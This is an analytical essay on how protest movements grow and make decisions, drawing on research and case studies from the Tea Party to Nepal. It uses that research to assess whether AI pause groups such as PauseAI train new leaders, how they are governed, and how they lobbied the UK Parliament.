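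But the buddies were strangers, and registering for a forum is neither risky nor expensive. The experiment shows that hearing from several people helps, but it didn't test whether those people have to be trusted friends. Centola told the magazine Undark that behaviour that is even a bit risky or costly "requires strong ties", but this experiment can't establish that. The people someone hears from also don't have to live nearby. The chapter *Complex contagions* (2022) points out that wide bridges can also form between groups of people on Facebook.

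Later work has narrowed the claim. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that anyone who wants a behaviour to spread should encourage ties between distant people, because people sometimes act without waiting for several others to act first. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, set out when clustered networks do better and when random ones do, given that clustered ties give each person more encouragement but random ties reach more people.

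For example, suppose activists have time for six conversations. They could arrange for two people to hear from three friends each, or for six people to hear from one activist each. Using invented figures, say the first conversation has a 5% chance of persuading someone to walk out of work, or a 30% chance of persuading them to give a signature. For either request, each later conversation has a 50% chance of persuading someone who is still undecided. The table below shows how many people the activists can expect to persuade.

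| | Two people, three conversations each | Six people, one conversation each |
|---|---|---|
| Walk out of work | 1.53 | 0.30 |
| Sign a petition | 1.65 | 1.80 |

Someone who hears about the walkout from three friends has a 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 chance of still refusing, or about 24%, so about 76% of such people join. Concentrating the conversations on a few people therefore works far better for the walkout. For the petition, spreading them out works slightly better, even though repeated requests still work better on any one person.

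Wan and colleagues ran simulations across the whole range of such probabilities. Random networks usually did as well as clustered ones or better. Even under the conditions that favoured them most, clustered networks were ahead by 5% in only 22% of the combinations. They did best where one contact achieved almost nothing and several contacts nearly always succeeded. Nobody knows how often each combination occurs in real life, so the share of real behaviours that clustering helps to spread may not be 22%. Clustering may well help to spread participation in a dangerous protest. If so, a pause group could reasonably send its petition to strangers but look for walkout participants in workplaces where several people already support it.

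### Falling success rates since 2010

Evidence on whole movements is harder to interpret because researchers cannot randomly assign fast-growing movements to countries. The best-known data come from the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who records mass campaigns around the world, most of which tried to remove a government or win independence. Wilmot (2021) reports that in Chenoweth's updated data, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen from 52% to 34%. Sojourners' *Why Today's Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful* reports a steeper fall in the success rate of major nonviolent movements, from about 70% in the 1990s to about 30% between 2010 and 2017. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which describes Chenoweth's research group, reports that about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010 have been defeated. These figures cover different periods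 and kinds of movement, so they may be compatible, and they all suggest a decline.

Chenoweth partly blames governments. An earlier account in Waging Nonviolence (2017) lists ways governments have become better at resisting: keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing the opposition, and strengthening their claim to legitimacy. Chenoweth also noted that governments can use the internet to watch and entrap activists, in an article that traced the growth in nonviolent uprisings to before the internet.

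In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth argues that the movements themselves have changed too, becoming smaller on average and relying more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation. Size matters a great deal in Chenoweth's work, which Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* sums up as finding "the larger, the better". More of the recent movements have also had a violent fringe, and many of the groups now trying nonviolent methods may lack the skill to use them well. This part of the explanation is close to Tufekci's.

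Online coordination may not be the main reason nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. Wilmot adds that the success rate of violent campaigns also fell, to 8%, the lowest in a century. Online coordination does not explain that decline, so something else, probably stronger governments, seems to have hurt both kinds of campaign.

The success rate could also fall without any movement becoming weaker. Suppose ten well-prepared movements start in one decade and six win. In the next decade, ten equally well-prepared movements start and six win, but online tools also allow ten poorly prepared movements to start, and one of those wins. The success rate drops from 60% to 35%, even though the number of victories rises from six to seven. To distinguish this explanation from Tufekci's, researchers would have to compare movements that faced similar governments and had similar support but grew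 at different speeds.

The data are also a poor guide to campaigns for a law. A government that would never give up power willingly might still accept safety tests for AI companies after some bad press coverage. A crowd large enough to frighten a dictator may not sway legislators who expect to be re-elected.

### Nepal's choice of a prime minister on Discord

Protesters in Nepal brought down a government in two days in September 2025. The authorities had blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people already angry about corruption went into the streets on September 8. Police killed 19 people that day. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned on September 9, while crowds set fire to the parliament building. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

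The protesters then had to decide who should govern, as the crowd in Tahrir Square did when Mubarak fell. Many of them debated candidates on Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers, where the youth organization Hami Nepal ran a server with more than 100,000 members. They held polls and settled on Sushila Karki, a former chief justice with a reputation for fighting corruption. Protest representatives then proposed her in talks with the army and the president. Karki was sworn in on September 12 as Nepal's first female prime minister. The president dissolved parliament and called an election for March 5, 2026.

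This is a serious counterexample to the idea that a movement without formal leaders cannot make decisions. Gezi Park's protesters talked for nine hours and agreed on nothing, while Nepal's found a candidate within days and got that candidate into office. Nepal's protesters had some advantages, though. An existing organization ran the server, and its moderators could keep the discussion going. The government had already fallen, and the protesters were negotiating with an army that wanted a civilian to take over quickly.

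The vote was also less representative than the server's size suggests. Only several thousand people voted, in a country of about 30 million, and anyone with a link could join, including people abroad. Choosing one widely respected person is also easier than agreeing on a programme. A movement that wants to shape what happens after an election needs candidates, local campaigners and a way to settle disagreements that last longer than a weekend. Nepal's protesters did not need any of these to remove Oli, and choosing Karki does not show that they had them.

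### Rain and the Tea Party

It is hard to tell whether a big protest strengthens a movement, because places with big protests usually had more supporters to begin with. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem by using rainfall on April 15, 2009, when the Tea Party held rallies across the United States. Rain keeps people at home but does not depend on a county's politics, so they compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with counties that were equally likely to have had it but stayed dry.

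Counties where it did not rain on the day of the Tea Party rallies had larger rallies, and the movement was stronger there afterwards. It had more local organizers, raised more money and drew more people to its rallies a year later. More residents came to share its opinions. In the 2010 congressional elections, Republicans gained well over one vote for each extra protester, so the rallies must have influenced people who did not attend. Members of Congress from areas with larger rallies also voted more conservatively.

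This study is the best evidence here that one day of mobilizing can have lasting effects, and it is unusual in covering participation, survival and policy together. It also bears on the dispute over whether a movement can build structure after it has drawn a crowd. Some people who went to a rally because the weather was good apparently later joined a local group or brought in others who did.

The method has weaknesses. Neighbouring counties share weather, so there are fewer independent comparisons than counties. Rain could also have affected the movement other than through turnout, for instance if television crews preferred to film in sunshine. The study compares larger rallies with smaller ones, so it does not show what would have happened if the organizers had spent the same effort training people instead. The Tea Party also had rich donors and a friendly television network, and a movement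 without them might gain less from larger rallies.

### From the Women's March to No Kings

The Women's March of January 21, 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration, began with Facebook posts and drew more than three million people across the United States. In *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, Larreboure and González (2021) applied the weather method to the march and found that larger marches raised turnout in the 2018 election and increased the vote for women and ethnic minority candidates, regardless of party. Like the Tea Party study, this one suggests that protests can affect people who did not attend.

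Leah Gose and Theda Skocpol's *Resist, Persist, and Transform* (2019) examines what local groups opposed to Trump did between the march and the election, drawing much of its evidence from Pennsylvania. Many of the founders were middle-aged or retired women with college degrees. Some groups started soon after Trump's election, and others grew out of the march, sometimes among people who had met on the way there. The groups held regular meetings, lobbied members of Congress and campaigned in elections. Thousands of groups registered with Indivisible, which began in December 2016 as an online guide to lobbying written by former congressional staff.

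The groups moved from a march to lobbying and then to elections, which Tufekci feared networked movements would be unable to do. But the shock of the 2016 election might have produced many of them without any march. A registration also shows only that somebody once started a group, and the busiest groups are the easiest for researchers to find. The groups' clearest opportunity to influence policy was the attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. The repeal failed in the Senate by one vote in July 2017. The groups' calls and visits may have helped, but with such a narrow margin, almost any other factor may have too.

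Indivisible lasted, and in 2025 it was among the main organizers of the "No Kings" protests against Trump's second administration. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2025), Chenoweth's team estimates that between 2 million and 4.8 million people took part in more than 2,150 No Kings events, and that the anti-Trump protests of 2025 were larger than those of 2017. The organizers put attendance at a second round in October at nearly seven million. An organization that came out of one surge of protest thus helped stage a bigger one eight years later, as the Englers would hope. But other groups from 2017 disappeared, and Trump's return to office might have led to large protests whoever organized them.

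Some supporters of these protests hoped to reach 3.5% of the population, because Chenoweth had found that governments almost never survived a nonviolent campaign that large. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, while No Kings drew an estimated 0.6% to 1.4% of the population. The 3.5% figure describes past campaigns to overthrow governments, and it doesn't show that a movement would win by bringing enough people to a march to reach it. By Tufekci's reasoning, a crowd of that size may also mean less now that crowds are easier to gather.

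The No Kings events were at least spread widely, much like the rallies in hundreds of districts that Tufekci suggests. Organizers could learn how many protesters later joined a local group by taking names at each event and checking who came to a meeting within six months.

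## Whether pause groups develop leaders or collect supporters

PauseAI Global describes its work in terms much like Han's. In a mid-2026 funding appeal, it cited *How Organizations Develop Activists* in support of what it calls "recursive organising", in which a chapter leader teaches others to do the chapter's work and helps the best of them become leaders who do the same. It gives the example of Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement this way. If the method works, the number of organizers can grow without the central office hiring them.

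PauseAI Global also cited McAdam's study of Freedom Summer and Centola's work on how costly behaviour spreads. It expects its volunteers to persuade friends whom a broadcast campaign would not move. It says people who join this way tend to stay because they get their own clearly defined work, but gave no figures on how long they stay. In its view, so many people already worry about AI that the group's growth depends on how many newcomers it can absorb and train.

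PauseAI's history offers some support for this. Meindertsma started a Discord server in 2023, found the first members online and held weekly calls. Individual volunteers, most of them new to campaigning, then started groups in their own countries. Some of them trained others, who founded or took over more national chapters, so some places have had two or three generations of leaders. But PauseAI Global admits that groups sometimes ended because one or two people got busy or moved away.

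An appeal to donors is a poor source of neutral evidence, but PauseAI gives similar advice in its guide to local organizing. It tells leaders to meet new volunteers one to one, find out what interests them and offer them a role, such as planning events or dealing with local journalists. It also recommends starting with friends, classmates and coworkers, and holding social events. The active chapters in Han's study did much the same. The guide's sample targets are less like Han's approach. They include a team of ten volunteers, 50 letters to Congress and three newspaper articles, but there is no target for how many volunteers can run an event themselves.

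The growth strategy on PauseAI's website has a similar gap. PauseAI lists "Give people responsibility" and "Help others grow" among its principles, then describes a newcomer's path from visiting the website and filling in a form to hearing from a welcome volunteer and joining a team. The path stops before the newcomer leads a team or recruits anyone, and without those steps the organizing is not recursive.

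### What people did after PauseCon

PauseCon workshops are meant to prepare organizers to go home and build local groups, according to *PauseCon London ’26*, PauseAI's invitation to the September 2026 event. Taking part is free, and PauseAI can provide three nights' accommodation. About 60 volunteers attended the first PauseCon in London in June 2025, and about 80 people from 15 countries attended the one in Brussels in February 2026.

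Attendance in September 2026 is less certain. PauseAI's sign-up page, *PauseCon London 2026*, lists 107 people as having gone. But PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* lists 96 for the 2025 event, which drew about 60 volunteers. If both pages overstate attendance by the same proportion, about 67 volunteers came in 2026. The extra people listed may also include speakers, staff, or people who joined only for the protest.

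Some participants started projects soon afterwards. After the 2025 event, PauseAI Germany collected about 150 professors' signatures for a public statement on AI, and the volunteer Didier Coeurnelle proposed and paid for the Brussels PauseCon. Within weeks of the Brussels event, participants had founded PauseAI Belgium, held the largest AI safety events in Czechia that year, and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for neglecting AI risk. PauseAI Germany also gained another full-time organizer.

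Each of these projects needed a leader, so they are much better evidence of organizing than attendance figures. But people who travel abroad for a weekend of training are already unusually committed, and Germany and Czechia had chapters before the Brussels event, so some of this work would probably have happened anyway. PauseAI Global also picked the examples. A list of what all 80 participants did over the next six months would be more informative, even if most of them did little.

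PauseAI US held a separate PauseCon in Washington in April 2026, which it billed in *PauseCon US* as its first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's enthusiastic account, describes local organizers from places as far apart as Boise and Anchorage. One had recruited people waiting in line at a music festival, and others immediately planned to do the same. Another had followed up with a representative's office for weeks until it gave its support. In these sessions, volunteers were teaching other volunteers, as recursive organising requires.

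The participants then took a lobbying workshop and met congressional staff. The attendee particularly liked meetings in which one person explained the technology and another explained the policy. Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, had booked the meetings for at least 60 people. The attendee thought this was the right decision but was sorry not to get much practice arranging meetings, which seemed like one of the hardest steps.

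An organizer of the kind Han describes might have coached each volunteer to ask for a meeting, and accepted that some would not get one. PauseAI US understandably did not risk that when people were flying in from Alaska for four days. It encouraged participants to follow up with the offices they visited. The number who later arranged a meeting themselves would be a good measure of what the event taught them.

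### Local groups and their leaders

To start a local group, PauseAI Germany first finds a potential leader among its volunteers or in nearby communities interested in AI safety. A full-time volunteer who looks after local groups plans a first event with people in the city, travels there, and helps them hand out leaflets and advertise online. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the national chapter tracks its progress. The chapter offers topics for meetings, but many groups try their own ideas, and the chapter repeats the successful ones elsewhere. If a leader has to go, the chapter is responsible for keeping the group stable.

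Of the activities that the pause groups describe, this one comes closest to organizing in Han's sense, because the new leader learns by running something real with help from a person who has done it before. The weak point may be the reliance on one travelling volunteer, as it was for IfNotNow when it relied on Moscovitch to lead its training sessions. If one person can start two groups a month, Germany gets at most 24 a year, however many potential leaders it finds. The method becomes recursive only when the leader of one city's group helps start the next.

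By mid-2026, PauseAI France had paid staff and more than 100 paying members, and had started ten local groups since December. Paying dues takes more commitment than signing a petition, though most Sierra Club members did nothing more than pay. The ten groups are better evidence of leadership development, because each probably needed at least one person willing to lead it. It is unclear how many of those leaders the French chapter trained, or how many of the groups will still be meeting after a year.

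Counts of new groups can overstate a movement's organized presence. In late 2025, the PauseAI newsletter *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* announced new volunteer groups in Canada, Serbia, Romania and India, for a total of 15 national chapters. By mid-2026, PauseAI Global was seeking money to expand in Asia and said it had not yet built an organized presence there. The Indian group had either lapsed or was too small to count as one.

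PauseAI US aimed to grow from about 30 local groups to about 75 during 2026, which would require at least 45 new leaders, plus a replacement for each one who left. PauseAI US's *Volunteer Opportunity* asks a local leader for 5 to 15 hours a week. The leader plans protests and other actions, recruits and coordinates volunteers, lobbies elected officials, gathers petition signatures and gets to know local activists and journalists. Leaders have a great deal of responsibility, but they have to fit their work into the national campaign strategy.

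It is less clear that PauseAI US teaches people to do this job. In April 2025, it welcomed applications from students with only a few months of campus organizing experience, and offered summer interns regular skills workshops. But another advertisement for the role, *Local Group Leader*, asks for strong grassroots organizing experience. If most leaders arrive with that experience, PauseAI US is mainly finding leaders whom other movements have trained. That is a sensible way for a small group in a hurry to start, but the group will eventually run out of experienced organizers who want an AI pause.

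New leaders may also get little coaching elsewhere. PauseAI expects national groups to coach and coordinate the local ones, but volunteers run most of the national groups too. A new leader may therefore depend on someone who has a full-time job and only a little more experience.

### Emails, petitions and statements

PauseAI Global also mobilizes, and on a larger scale, through transactional actions such as emails and petition signatures. In early 2026, it introduced Activoice, an online tool that lets a supporter send a personalized email to a representative in under a minute. Each chapter chooses which politicians to target. The first coordinated campaign, around an AI summit in India, involved twelve chapters and produced thousands of petition signatures and thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. In a later campaign about jobs, the French chapter's supporters sent an estimated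 1,000 or more emails.

PauseAI Global ran campaigns for more than two years with no way to track how many people took part, until the India campaign gave it its first participation numbers. Its statement that recruits tend to stay must rest largely on what its organizers have noticed, since counting emails does not show who stayed, and organizers are more likely to remember the people who did.

PauseAI Global argues that representatives care less about how well people write than about how many constituents took the trouble to find out whom to contact and think about what to say. This is a reasonable explanation of why letters work, but it is a poor fit for Activoice, which removes most of that effort. By Tufekci's reasoning about signals, an office that recognizes emails from such a tool will give each one less weight. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a list of ways for the public to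 help, Wiblin (2026) likewise emphasizes that representatives take "personal, effortful contact" very seriously. Thousands of quick emails may still get an office's attention, but when they are spread over 14 countries, few politicians can have received many.

ControlAI also offers quick online tools, but it is close to what McAlevey calls advocacy and has less need to turn supporters into leaders. It would be unfair to judge ControlAI by how many leaders it trains, but that standard is fair for PauseAI because it has promised to build a movement.

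Open statements require even less of supporters than emails do. PauseAI and ControlAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Endorsing a statement doesn't train anyone, but it could give a local pause group a reason to call a local branch of either union and ask to speak to its members. If the group made that call, the declaration would help with organizing.

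A planned group called Firebell would make recruitment its main activity. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes that people join by endorsing a statement that AI is an emergency, then spread the word and recruit more members. They could help one another in a private forum, and the group might keep a leaderboard of who had recruited whom. Joining would be as easy as signing a petition, but Firebell would ask every member to recruit others, which Han treats as a late step in a leader's development. The group might grow fast and still have few members who had run anything together, though a leaderboard would show which of them had brought in others.

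PauseAI can use Activoice and still be a good organizer, since Han's most active chapters mobilized too. It finds potential leaders through the tool if a local volunteer phones each sender in town and invites them to help plan an event, but it only collects supporters if it just asks the senders to email again.

### How many people do the work

PauseAI UK has given the clearest figures on its volunteers. In the first half of 2026, about 20 people each spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, not counting time at events. About 100 took part fairly reliably in events or other activities when prompted. PauseAI UK can mobilize these 100 people, but its future leaders are more likely to come from the 20 who help behind the scenes.

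Three hours a month is also a low threshold. The median local Sierra Club group had four volunteers who gave five hours a week. PauseAI UK covers a whole country and may not have many more than four volunteers who give that much time. But it is far younger than the Sierra Club, and a year earlier one person had largely run it alone.

PauseAI UK hopes eventually to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, 100 times the number who now take part reliably. It defined a dedicated volunteer as someone who gives five hours a month, including time at events. It also pictured 20 volunteers in each of the UK's 650 parliamentary constituencies, which would take 13,000 people. It put its chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society at about 20% with its current staff and funding, and about 50% with ten staff. These are guesses by people who believe in the project.

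PauseAI UK expects people to join mainly because they become worried as AI improves, search for a group and find PauseAI, so it concentrates on giving them something to do. This is efficient, but it produces what McAlevey calls a self-selecting group. Munson's research on anti-abortion activists suggests that PauseAI UK could also recruit people who do not yet care about AI, through friends who do. Its social events may already bring in some people this way.

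An old, undated PauseAI roadmap lists more than 2,000 members on its Discord server and more than 100 volunteers, or very roughly one volunteer for every 20 members. By mid-2026, about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month. PauseAI Global said a shortage of money kept the federation from taking in newcomers as fast as they arrived, though some chapters had room.

A rough calculation suggests money may not be the only problem. PauseAI asks its welcome volunteers for two to five hours a week for at least three months, and they may hold one-to-one calls with new members. If each call takes 45 minutes, including follow-up, calling 200 people a month would take 150 hours. A volunteer who gives three and a half hours a week contributes about 15 hours a month, so ten volunteers could make all these calls.

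Recursive organising should fairly easily produce ten such people in an organization that says it has thousands of supporters and volunteers. The backlog may mean that this was not yet happening by mid-2026. But calling applicants is only part of bringing them in. Many may live far from any local group, and someone experienced has to supervise whatever they do next.

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), the newest roundup of these groups, was published on November 25. It includes a warning that the groups wrote most of their own summaries and that the claims have not been independently checked. The same caution applies to nearly every number here, because the groups supplied the figures themselves, often while asking for donations, and few would choose to publicize how many volunteers had left.

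### How the activities rate by Han's criteria

The table rates each activity on four parts of Han's account of how volunteers become leaders. The ratings are based on how the group designed the activity, so they do not show how well it works in practice. For marches, they cover only the people who attend.

| Activity | Shared work | Responsibility | Coaching | Recruiting others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
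| PauseCon workshops | Yes | Mostly in later projects | Yes, for a few days | Yes, as a skill to take home |
| Congressional meetings at the Washington PauseCon | Often | Some, but staff booked the meetings | Yes, beforehand | No |
| Starting a local group in Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes, before and after the first event | Yes |
| Leading a PauseAI US local group | Yes | Yes, within the national strategy | Unclear | Yes |
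| Attending a march | Briefly | No | No | Only if people bring friends |
| Sending an email with Activoice | No | No | No | No |
| Signing a petition or open statement | No | No | No | Only if people share it |
| Joining Firebell (planned) | Optional | Optional | Informal, from other members | Yes, as the main task |

Some events do not fit neatly into one row. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that the London march of February 2026 ended with an assembly where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups. Those who stayed met people with different concerns, which most marchers don't do. Participants did not have to carry out a task together afterwards, but organizers could have used the discussions to find people willing to do so.

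PauseAI does organize, but many more people have sent its emails or signed its petitions than have been through its training. The three PauseCons in London and Brussels had room for at most about 250 participants in total, even if the sign-up page's figure of 107 is right and nobody came twice. The first Activoice campaign alone produced thousands of emails, though some people may have sent several. This is normal, since even the best organizers train only a fraction of their supporters. It matters more whether the trained minority is growing through its own efforts, which can't be determined from the published figures.

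### Three numbers that would settle it

Pause groups could find out whether they develop leaders or collect supporters by following everyone who joined in a particular month. After six months, they would count how many were still active, how many were leading something, and how many had recruited another active person. They would have to define these terms in advance. "Active" might mean having helped with a task or come to a meeting in the past month, because opening a newsletter takes too little effort to count.

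An invented example shows why all three numbers are necessary. Two chapters each take in 100 newcomers in January. By July, the first chapter still has 40 of them, but only two lead anything, and the 40 have brought in just four other active people. The second chapter has kept only 25, but eight of them lead something and the 25 have brought in 20 others. The chapters are almost identical by head count, with 44 active people in the first and 45 in the second. If the press lost interest in AI and newcomers stopped finding the website, the first chapter would probably shrink, while the second would have a much better chance of replacing the people it lost.

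Pause groups may already have some of these records. PauseAI UK has a platform where volunteers join or start projects, claim tasks and report progress. PauseAI Global was setting up a contact database in mid-2026. Either could show who was still active after six months and who had started a project, but someone would also need to ask newcomers who had invited them.

PauseAI would still need a randomized test to find out whether its training made the difference, and its backlog of applicants would make one easier to run. Since it cannot give everyone a personal welcome, it could choose by lot who gets one. If 200 people applied in a month, 100 would get a call and a task to do with a local volunteer, and the rest would get the usual emails.

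Suppose 20 of the people called were still active after six months, compared with ten of the others. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about once in 20 tries. At the same rates, three months of applicants would give 60 against 30, a gap that luck would produce less than once in 1,000 tries. Fewer people become leaders than stay active, so measuring the effect on leadership would take longer. If 2% of the people called and 1% of the others ended up leading something, PauseAI would need about a year of applicants to tell the difference from luck.

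## Whether pause groups can make decisions, change course and survive setbacks

When the government made the Gezi Park protesters an offer, nobody had the authority to answer it, so better-trained volunteers might not have saved the protest. PauseAI had a milder form of this problem in its first years. It has since given a few paid staff the power to make decisions, which makes it quicker but gives members little control over its leaders.

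### From a Discord server to a paid executive

PauseAI began on Discord, and a leadership team of about twenty people then shaped its direction. Different members came to different meetings, so a decision could depend on who attended, and anyone who had missed the discussion could reopen it the following week. Freeman's warning about hidden leaders applies to such a team, because a newcomer could hardly tell whom to persuade or blame.

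Maxime Fournes took over as chief executive of PauseAI Global in December 2025 and runs it with one director for organizing and another for communications. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders give their views through an advisory council. The group also moved its decisions from Discord to a shared database, under the rule "if it is not written down, it does not exist". People who join later can look up what the group decided without knowing anyone who was there.

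The executive team reports to a board. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation whose board manages its money. Meindertsma serves on the board without pay, alongside Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Otto Barten as secretary. Under Dutch law a foundation has no members, so PauseAI's supporters have no right to elect or remove the board unless the foundation's own rules grant one. When PauseAI Global described its new structure to donors in mid-2026, it mentioned no elections, and it gave the advisory council a chance to comment but no veto.

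### What the charter lets chapters decide

In a federation charter dated March 26, PauseAI (2026) promised its chapters "significant local autonomy" and respect for their sovereignty. In return, each chapter accepts a common mission, values, public positions and code of conduct. A chapter can add to these but not contradict them.

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Mission, values and public positions | PauseAI Global |
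| International campaigns | PauseAI Global coordinates them |
| Local campaigns and tactics | The chapter |
| Whether a new local group can use PauseAI's resources | The country chapter's leader or Global's organizing director |
| Important or national press requests | Global's communications director |
| Who may use the PauseAI name | PauseAI Global, through a licence it can revoke |

PauseAI Global's strongest power over its chapters is the licence, which it can withdraw. By mid-2026, it was also arranging to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, so that it could withdraw those too.

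Suppose a parliament offers mandatory safety tests for AI, and the national PauseAI chapter wants to accept them and stop asking for a pause. It could not do so under the PauseAI name, because that would contradict the common position. If it went ahead, the central organization could take away the name and perhaps the accounts the chapter uses to reach its followers. But it could not make the volunteers stay, and it could not take the chapter's money, because chapters are becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own. The volunteers could start again under another name, though they would lose the one newcomers search for.

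These rules solve much of the problem the Gezi protesters had. An official who wants to negotiate knows whom to call, and the person who answers can speak for the organization. In Germany, politicians deal with the PauseAI chapter's main lobbyist. The chapter's co-leader handles important press and policy questions and takes them to PauseAI Global, as the co-leader explained in the discussion below PauseAI's funding appeal.

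But members may not feel bound by an agreement they had no part in. Han's argument about bargaining depends on members having helped make the strategy and therefore standing by their leaders after a compromise. PauseAI's supporters also want different things. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or complaints about AI. The executive might lose that half if it accepted a law that dealt only with extinction, and might lose the rest if it accepted a law about jobs or data centres.

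Chapters influence one another's decisions. A volunteer in Australia suggested guidelines for investors that would take account of how much a company contributes to catastrophic risk. When a director of the Australian chapter raised the idea at a meeting of national representatives, someone with experience of climate campaigning warned within minutes of a flaw the chapter had missed, which was that companies could use such a scheme to look responsible without changing anything. But the discussion was only consultative, and chapters would need a vote to stop the centre from doing something they opposed.

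PauseAI has reason to be wary of giving everyone a vote. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September 2026. If each had received a vote, people who had joined that week could have outvoted everyone who had built the organization since 2023. A company or political party could also have told its own people to sign up. PauseAI could avoid these risks by giving votes only to people who have volunteered for six months, or by letting chapters elect one or two board members. Sunrise's founders came to favour elections after their volunteers had lost most of their influence to staff, and PauseAI could hold elections before that happens to its own volunteers.

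### Pull the Plug's assemblies

Pull the Plug puts much more emphasis on letting people decide. It demands binding citizens' assemblies, which its *Let People Control AI* describes as juries of ordinary people. Its marches have also ended with people's assemblies open to anyone who marched.

The first followed the London march of February 2026, which Pull the Plug and PauseAI UK organized together. Another group, Assemble, ran a session for dozens of people in a church hall in Bloomsbury. Real Media reported that the participants developed a strategy for action and movement-building, which Pull the Plug would promote in the following months. One attendee, commenting on PauseAI's appeal, remembered a more modest exercise in which people discussed their concerns at tables of about eight, one person from each table reported them to the room, and someone combined the reports into a longer list.

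PauseAI told donors that people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The attendee saw no such convergence and thought nobody had changed their mind. The organizers had made a pause the march's official demand before it began. Real Media and the attendee may be describing different parts of the afternoon. But if the assembly mainly produced a list of worries, the organizers still had to choose what to do about them, and so kept most of the power.

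Pull the Plug scheduled another people's assembly after its December 5 march, to discuss the results of what it calls the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI. Open meetings like this let marchers speak and meet one another, but they are a weak basis for binding decisions because those who can stay until the evening may not represent those who went home. Pull the Plug would show that its assemblies have real authority if it let one overrule its founders on something important, such as which demand to drop in a negotiation.

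### Many tactics, one demand

PauseAI has kept protesting since 2023 while adding other tactics, so it has avoided the tactical freeze that Tufekci saw in Egypt, where activists kept trying to fill the same square. Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, was one of only two people at that chapter's first protest in 2023. PauseAI lists an early protest at OpenAI in San Francisco and several international rounds of protests. Chapters have since added open letters, training, parliamentary events and legislative amendments. In early 2026, PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament that eight members attended, and the French chapter asked municipal election candidates to make AI safety pledges.

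The independent PauseAI US also uses a wide range of tactics. PauseAI reported that PauseAI US volunteers were among those who contacted senators in 2025 about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, a margin so large that the volunteers' calls probably did not decide the result. PauseAI US has also worked on a possible ballot initiative to make AI developers liable for harm and offered to be a plaintiff in lawsuits against AI companies.

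A group that tries many things adapts only if it drops what fails and does more of what works. Some of PauseAI's work looks scattered instead. In an old roadmap, PauseAI planned letter-writing workshops, podcasts, short videos, advertisements and alliances, all without new funding, and reported that it had given volunteers more than €40,000 in small grants for their own projects. PauseAI had no participation figures for its campaigns until 2026, so it had little basis for choosing among them. In one clear but minor case of learning, the group began planning its events around more definite aims after a team retreat produced no clear results.

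Scattered effort does less harm in a federation than in a single office, because if 15 chapters each try something different, the others can copy whatever succeeds. PauseAI France turned its campaign around a G7 summit into a kit for other chapters, and PauseAI Global was considering using the British chapter's volunteer platform for the whole federation. This works if somebody compares the results, including the disappointing ones. For example, a chapter planning a similar event would want to know that about two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and a few staff came when PauseAI UK showed a documentary about AI legislation in Parliament in October 2025.

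PauseAI would find it harder to change its demand than its tactics, because the demand is in its name. PauseAI UK welcomes this as protection against the temptation to ask for less. In replies to readers of its appeal, PauseAI called a pause a means to an end and argued that a large public worried about catastrophe would also help to win other policies, such as red lines or an international AI agency. But the name would be a handicap if a government offered a useful law that fell short of a pause, because supporters who had joined a group called PauseAI could reasonably feel cheated if it accepted.

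### The campaign on the cyber security bill

PauseAI UK's work in Parliament is the clearest example of one tactic building on another. In August 2025, the group published a letter criticizing Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, and more than 60 UK politicians signed it. That December, several of the MPs who had signed spoke in a debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organize. The group sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes that the MPs Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam used its notes.

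PauseAI UK then looked for MPs to propose amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services from cyberattack. Mohamed tabled one of its amendments. Lake did not table the one it offered him, but stayed in contact. A committee of MPs considered several AI amendments to the bill in February 2026. One, included in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, would have made the authority that receives cyber incident reports share technical information with the government's AI Security Institute within 72 hours if the incident materially involved machine learning. PauseAI UK did not specify which amendment was its own.

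Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a Commons debate on June 16 about further changes to the bill. The bill then went to the House of Lords, where UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows amendments still arriving in late August. By then, PauseAI UK had put a proposal before Parliament but could not yet have changed the law. One MP can table an amendment, so the proposal is good evidence that PauseAI UK had Mohamed's attention but weak evidence that it could put pressure on the government.

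Another proposed amendment to the same bill attracted more sponsors. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have given ministers "last-resort powers" to step in if AI in a data centre caused an emergency. Its sponsors included seven Labour MPs and two Conservatives, as well as Mohamed and Lake. ControlAI, the professional campaign group, keeps a copy on its website. If ControlAI's lobbying helped bring these sponsors together, a small professional group can win cross-party support for an amendment without a mass movement.

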